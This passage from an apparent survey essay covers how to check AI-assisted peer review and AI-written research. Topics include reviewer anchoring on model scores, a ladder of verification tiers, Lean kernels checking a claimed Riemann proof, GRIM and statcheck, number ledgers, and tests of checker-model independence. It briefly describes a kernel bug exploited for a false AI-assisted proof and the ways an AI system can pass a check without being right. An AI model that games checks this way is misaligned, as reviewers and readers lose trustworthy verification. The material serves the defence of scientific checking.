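The ICML comparison does not rule out an effect like the one at ICLR 2024. If a quarter of papers are borderline, raising their chance of acceptance by 4.9 points would raise the overall rate by about 1.2 points, which is within the comparison's margin of error of about 2 points. The experiment also compared groups by policy, and many reviewers ignored theirs. In the samples, Pangram's software classified 59 percent of reviews as human-written in the first group and 37 percent in the second.

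Equal averages also don't show that reviewers judged independently, since a model could raise some scores and lower others while making the reviewers of each paper agree more. Their errors would then cancel less, and the papers' average scores would be more spread out. The spread was slightly smaller under the permissive policy, with a standard deviation of 0.72 compared with 0.74. This is weak evidence that the reviewers had not converged. Models tend to use a narrower range of scores than people do, as GPT-5 did in Fichtl and colleagues' test, and that could hide an increase in spread.

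AI help may also change what reviewers write about. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that AI-assisted reviewers devoted a larger share of their reviews to summary and a smaller share to originality.

### Feedback after the referee has judged

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested a system that leaves the first judgement to the referee. About an hour after reviewers at ICLR 2025 submitted their reviews, the system, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, sent some of them private comments. These suggested ways to make vague criticisms specific, pointed to passages that might answer the reviewers' questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. The system did not suggest new criticisms and had no access to the reviewers' scores. One reviewer had asked how the method performed on the Llama model. The system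 pointed out a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

In a randomized experiment by Thakkar and colleagues, 18,946 reviews received comments. Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of these, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group, so the comments prompted a revision of about one review in six. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. But those 100 reviews came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60 percent of the suggestions, so the average revision may have improved less.

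The comments did not significantly change average scores or acceptance rates, as we would expect if they helped reviewers explain their judgements without replacing them. The study did not measure whether reviewers found more errors.

### Reading the machine's verdict first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or opinion one sees. A referee who would have given a paper 4 might give it 6 after reading a model's score of 7, and believe the 6 is an independent judgement.

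A simple calculation shows when this does harm. Suppose three referees and a model are equally accurate and make independent errors, and each referee moves a fraction w of the way from their own score towards the model's. If one unaided score has an error variance of 1, the average of the three referees' scores has an error variance of

(1 − w)² / 3 + w².

Dividing 1 by this variance gives the effective number of votes.

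| How far each referee moves towards the model | Effective number of votes | Gaps between referees' scores, compared with no anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.0 | 100% |
| A quarter of the way | 4.0 | 75% |
| Half of the way | 3.0 | 50% |
| Three quarters of the way | 1.7 | 25% |
| All the way | 1.0 | 0% |

A little influence from the model helps, because the model acts as a fourth referee, but when the influence is strong, the model's errors dominate. The editor sees only that the referees agree more closely, which is normally a reason for confidence. In the fourth row, the panel looks almost unanimous but is worth less than two referees. If the model is less accurate than the referees, less influence is enough to do harm.

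No published experiment seems to have measured how strongly referees anchor on a model's verdict. Kim and colleagues cite research from other fields in which AI assistance biased people's judgements, and one reviewer in their survey said they had sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". At AAAI, only about one in seven committee respondents said the AI report had changed their evaluation, but people may not notice when they have anchored. A direct test would randomly assign referees to see the model's report before or after recording their own score, and would include some reports with known mistakes.

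An experiment at NeurIPS 2026 comes closer than earlier studies to measuring how independently referees judge. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without a model's help, consult a model freely, or consult it with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The conference logs all the reviewers' questions and the model's answers, so researchers could trace whether a criticism first came from the model. NeurIPS does not appear to have published results yet. The experiment does not compare reviewers who read the model's opinion first with those who read it last, and volunteers who know about the logging may be more careful than usual.

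### The case for assisted referees

Human panels are not fully independent either. Referees in one field often share training and follow the same fashions, and in Kohli's tests ten people's votes were equivalent to only four to six independent ones. Liang, Zhang and colleagues found that two human reviewers of the same ICLR paper overlapped on about 35 percent of the points they raised, while GPT-4 and a human reviewer overlapped on about 39 percent. By this measure, replacing one of two human reviewers with GPT-4 would reduce the variety of points only slightly. But the study paired one old model with a person, and two reviewers who both rely on a model would probably overlap more.

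Independent judgment is also of little use if referees find almost no flaws. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, while GPT-4 could detect some such flaws. A tired referee may well catch more flaws with a model than without one.

In the ICML survey, 76 percent of referees who use models said that it improved their reviews, and a similar share said that it saved time. But area chairs rated reviews under the permissive policy only 0.08 points higher than reviews under the ban, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and adjusting for length removed about half of that difference. Kim and colleagues found no difference in quality when they compared reviews of the same paper by reviewers they had randomly assigned to the two policies.

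Referees can benefit from a model's recall and still judge a paper separately. Suppose three tired referees each find 10 percent of a paper's errors, a model finds 50 percent, and all four miss errors independently. Together, the three referees find 27 percent. If they merely sign the model's report, they find 50 percent. If they first write down what they found themselves and then add the model's findings, they find 64 percent. But this takes more time than signing the report, and many of the reviewers who admitted using models inappropriately at ICML said they did so because they had too many papers to review.

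## Checks that do not depend on a model's judgement

Independent referees are hard to find when many of them use a model, but some checks don't rely on anyone's opinion. A program can confirm that a proof follows the rules of logic, that a reported average is possible, or that a number in a paper matches one in an output file. No model decides the result, so the check can't repeat an author model's misunderstandings. But each check covers only part of what a paper claims.

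### A ladder of checks

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank checks on AI-produced research in eight tiers. They ask whether a claim that passes a check must be true, and whether an AI system could pass it without being right. The table shows five tiers. The other three are comparing citations with their sources (tier 4), scores from models trained to judge answers (tier 5), and agreement among agents (tier 7).

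| Check | Tier | What a pass shows | How a false claim can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | 1 | The formal statement is true | The formal statement differs from the claim in the paper |
| Running code against a test | 2 | The code gives the expected output in that case | A wrong method gives the expected output |
| Physical measurement or simulation | 3 | The prediction held in that experiment | The result was luck, or the paper reads too much into it |
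| A human expert's judgement | 6 | The expert found no serious fault | The expert missed the fault |
| A model's own judgement | 8 | The model found no serious fault | The model shares the author's mistake, or the wording sways it |

The top and bottom of the ladder are easy to accept, but the order in the middle depends on the claim. Running code is the better check when the claim is about what a program does, and collecting new data is better when it is about pupils. Rerunning the breakfast study's code would only repeat its mistake, whereas giving breakfasts to other pupils would probably expose the false result. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong mechanism can produce a correct number, but they assume that the answers to their two questions improve together. That assumption fails here because a rerun is hard for an agent to fake, but a successful one provides little evidence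 about the effect of breakfast.

One paper may contain claims on several tiers of the ladder. When an astronomy agent decides where to point a telescope, the observation tests that decision, but nothing tests the agent's interpretation of the light. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked claim in a paper can make the others seem more credible. They also found that, of 24 AI research systems, 83 percent had public code but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

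### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only at inputs with a real part of ½.

The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), so no referee could have read it in the usual way. But a computer can check every step, because a formal proof spells them all out down to the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In Lean, a small program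 called the kernel accepts or rejects each step, regardless of how persuasive the writing is.

Eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the mathematical one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? And is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

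The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on all four points the day after the release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and several proof-checking kernels written by different programmers accepted the proof.

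Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports another check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and nanoda, an independently written kernel, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind the result. Rubinstein used Claude Code to run these checks, but the results came from the kernels rather than from Claude's opinion of its own proof, and anyone can repeat the checks with the published scripts.

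Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers say they fixed the bug within an hour of the report (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). A second bug, outside the kernel, made Lean appear to accept a nonsense proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits explains in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that the trick was visible in the list of axioms, which included an extra one that assumes Lean's compiler is correct.

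Checking a proof with several kernels makes it less likely that one bug will let a false proof through. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional ones. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, as long as the set theory behind that proof is consistent. A version called con-ron, written in another programming language, protects against bugs in Lean's own compiler.

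Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. So Claude helped write both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers. This overlap matters much less than it would with a machine referee, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, and kernels that Claude did not write also accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

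### Why people still have to read the theorem

A kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement has the intended meaning. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is to state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c. This statement compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

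People would notice that slip because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally limited Fermat's theorem to cases where a is larger than c, a beginner could prove it, since aⁿ alone would exceed cⁿ. The kernel would accept the proof.

For the Riemann proof, people need to read only about twenty lines, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. One clause excludes the input 1, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives zeta an artificial value there, about −0.977. The first formal statement lacked this clause, as Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out. The clause makes no difference because the artificial value is not 0. If it had been 0, the function would have had a zero with real part 1, and the statement without the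 clause would have been false.

Loeffler and Stoll published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adapted the statement to fit the proof. The release also proves a more general hypothesis, but it supplies its own statements for that one, so those need more careful reading.

Other statements are much longer. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the crucial definitions. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code"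 could easily assume that the code states the main theorem.

### Impossible means and inconsistent p-values

Most papers contain no theorem for a kernel to check, but many contain numbers that must be consistent with each other. The GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) test checks whether a reported average is possible.

Suppose 20 pupils rate their breakfast from 1 to 7 in whole numbers, and a paper reports an average of 3.48. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so 3.48 is impossible.

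With 20 answers, an average can have only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit endings (.00, .05, .10 and so on). If a typing error put two random digits after the decimal point, GRIM would catch it about 80 percent of the time. With 60 answers, it would catch about 40 percent of such errors. *Statistical heartburn* notes that when a paper gives two decimal places, the test works only for samples below 100. It would therefore be useless for the breakfast study's groups of 300.

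An impossible average shows that a paper contains an error, but not what the error is. The number of pupils could be wrong, for example. If 25 pupils answered instead of 20, their ratings could add up to 87, and 87 / 25 is exactly 3.48. *Tools of the data detective* describes carelessness as the likely explanation and dishonesty as a rare one. The error also may not affect the conclusion. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, which combines results from many animal studies, found possible inconsistencies in seven of the 11 studies it tested with GRIM. Leaving out those seven did not materially change the combined estimates.

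A program called statcheck checks the p-values reported in papers. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05. Papers often report the p-value with a test statistic and its degrees of freedom, a number related to the sample size. Statcheck can recalculate the p-value from those two numbers.

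Suppose a paper reports t(28) = 1.80, p = .04. The recalculated p-value is .08, which is no longer significant. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) classifies this as a decision error. But .04 would be correct if the researchers had run a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction, so someone still has to read the paper to check which test they used.

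*Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* used statcheck on 173 articles and found at least one inconsistency in 67 of them (39 percent). The count leaves out one extreme article, in which all 15 recognised results of one type were inconsistent. One of these results was χ²(120) = 9.8, p = .002, for which statcheck calculated a p-value of 1. The reported p-value would be correct with one degree of freedom, so the authors may have put the number of participants in place of the degrees of freedom.

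Published figures for statcheck's accuracy seem to conflict. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites validation studies in which the program caught more than 83 percent of inconsistencies and cleared more than 96 percent of correct results. A 2017 postscript to Schmidt's *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) puts the program's recall at 52 percent and its precision at 60 percent.

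Both can be right. Schmidt's figures come from 1,120 results, of which statcheck did not recognise 435, often because of unusual formatting. It correctly flagged 29 inconsistencies, missed an estimated 27 and raised 19 false alarms. If inconsistencies were as common among the unrecognised results as among the rest, about 22 of the 27 misses were there. In that case, statcheck caught 29 of about 34 inconsistencies (85 percent) among the results it recognised, and cleared 97 percent of the correct ones. Only 60 percent of its flags were correct because inconsistencies are rare.

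Neither test fits well on the ladder, because a failure is informative but a pass shows very little. Someone who invented a whole dataset and calculated every number from it would pass both.

### Ledgers that trace each number

Authors can also keep a ledger, a table that links each number in a paper to its source. In the breakfast study, one row might link the 4-point difference to a line in a results file and give the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. Changing even one character in the file changes the fingerprint, so a program can confirm that the file is the original and has 4.0 on that line.

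*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), a study of a method for examining neural networks, has a ledger that also records each number's unit and how the researchers combined the data. A program recalculates the numbers from the stored files, and the interpretation is checked separately. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) links every number to a file and line. A program has rechecked all the rows, but the paper states that independent people have not yet signed them off.

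A research assistant described in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) records such links automatically. It marks each file as current, stale or unverified, and flags any citation of a file that has since changed. This would catch an agent that reran an analysis without updating the paper.

Most AI-written papers have no ledger, so a checker has to work out where each number came from. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' data, a check that only searched the files for a matching number accepted 87 to 95 percent of the numbers that came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. They built a program that uses no language model. It compares the context of a number in the paper with that of possible sources in the files, and tests whether nearby decoy numbers would match just as well.

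The program certified 85 claims, and people confirmed 78 of them (92 percent). But it certified only 23 percent of the claims it examined. Most of the rest also had proper support, so a journal that treated every uncertified number as false would usually be wrong. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the supported numbers but accepted about three times as many misplaced numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using both.

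Even a complete ledger would not catch the error in the breakfast study, because the incorrect 4.0 would be in the results file at the location listed in the ledger.

### Measuring whether a checker is independent

When no program can check the work, an editor may need a model as the checker and want to know whether it shares the author model's weaknesses. Ghanem proposes a way to measure this. The tester first collects the author model's own flaws, for example by giving it problems with known answers. The tester then adds flaws of the same kinds from other sources, such as people or unrelated models, and some flawless work to reveal a checker that flags everything. The checker receives all of it without labels showing the sources.

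Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Author model's own flaws | Flaws from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the test | 80 | 80 |
| Flaws the checker misses | 36 | 20 |
| Miss rate | 45% | 25% |

Dividing 45 by 25 gives a coincident-failure ratio of 1.8, where 1 would mean independence. With 80 flaws of each kind, the true ratio could plausibly be between 1.1 and 2.8. With only 20 of each and the same miss rates, the range would be 0.7 to 4.4, so the test could not rule out independence.

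The comparison is fair only if the two sets of flaws are about equally hard to find. If the author model's flaws are subtle and the added ones are crude, any checker will have a high ratio. A tester could give the same material to a very different checker, such as a human expert. If the expert's ratio is also 1.8, the author model's flaws are probably just harder to find, and the checking model may have no special blind spot for them.

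Ghanem recommends calculating a separate ratio for each type of flaw, because a checker may be independent on arithmetic but not on study design. Ghanem also recommends repeating the measurement whenever either model changes, and keeping the test material secret so that nobody can tune a model to it. Ghanem has not yet tried the procedure.

Choosing a checker from another company is much easier. The checker will have different fine-tuning and often a different underlying model, but its training text will still overlap with that of the model that wrote the research. Ghanem cites a study of about 331,000 programs written by nine leading models, in which at least 62 percent of the programs had security flaws and the models made broadly the same errors. In another study, with twelve models, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if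 the programs had failed independently. So a different model does help, but the company's name is a poor guide to how much. A proof kernel or statcheck differs more from the model that wrote the research, because it works in a different way from any language model.

### Reviews that produce evidence

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that AI reviewers should act as auditors, producing evidence that other people can check, and that developers should stop training them to imitate human reviews or predict their scores.

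Their argument rests on a simple model of a conference. If reviewers verify a paper, its score equals its true value. If they don't, they judge by superficial signs, and the score also contains a random error. Let q be the probability that reviewers verify a paper, and r the variance of those errors divided by the variance of the papers' true values. You and colleagues calculate the correlation between score and true value as

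1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r).

If r is 4 and reviewers can verify half of the papers, the correlation is 0.71. If submissions double and reviewing capacity stays the same, reviewers can verify only a quarter of the papers, and the correlation falls to 0.55.

The formula seems too optimistic because it treats every score as a blend of verified and unverified judgement. If reviewers verify only some papers, as in the model's description, (1 − q)² should be (1 − q), and the correlations become 0.58 and 0.50. The main conclusion still holds, since more verification still raises the correlation.

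In a second part of the model, authors divide their effort between being right and looking right. If verification is rare enough and looking right is rewarded enough, authors who care only about their scores put no effort into being right. You et al. point out that this could happen at a conference that earned its good reputation when it checked more. The prediction is untested, and many researchers care about more than scores.

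The journal run by AI agents gives some support to the proposal, because its guest editor learned which criticisms mattered by running scripts that tested them.

### Claims without a mechanical test

These checks do not work for much of empirical science. No program can establish that a questionnaire measures happiness, or that pupils' scores rose because of the food at a school breakfast rather than the extra attention they received there. Ding and colleagues give the example of an agent that predicts the outcome of a clinical trial. A reviewer can confirm that the agent's sources exist and its reasoning is coherent, but only the trial can show whether the prediction is right.

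For such claims, a model can at least reduce the number of candidates that experts have to read. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems, without letting the checker use Lean or see the answers. The system first searches a solution for possible errors, then judges separately whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. It aims to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while wrongly rejecting at most 5 percent of the valid ones.

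On research-level problems, a version with extra training rejected 62 percent of the wrong solutions, while repeated voting by the same underlying model rejected 36 percent. If one solution in 20 is valid, experts without a filter would have to read 20 solutions for each valid one. Voting would reduce that to about 14, and the new system would reduce it to between eight and nine. Nie and colleagues set the cutoff for rejection using the correct verdicts, so the system may do worse on problems that nobody has solved.

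Even a perfect check will pass work that meets a mistaken specification (the description of what the work is supposed to do). Suppose the breakfast researchers had proved in Lean that their program correctly averages the score column for each group. The proof would be valid, but the 4-point difference would still be false because the specification should have excluded the 99s. As Ghanem points out, formal tools compare work with a stated requirement and can't determine whether the requirement is right. Someone who knows what a 99 means in that file has to read the specification.
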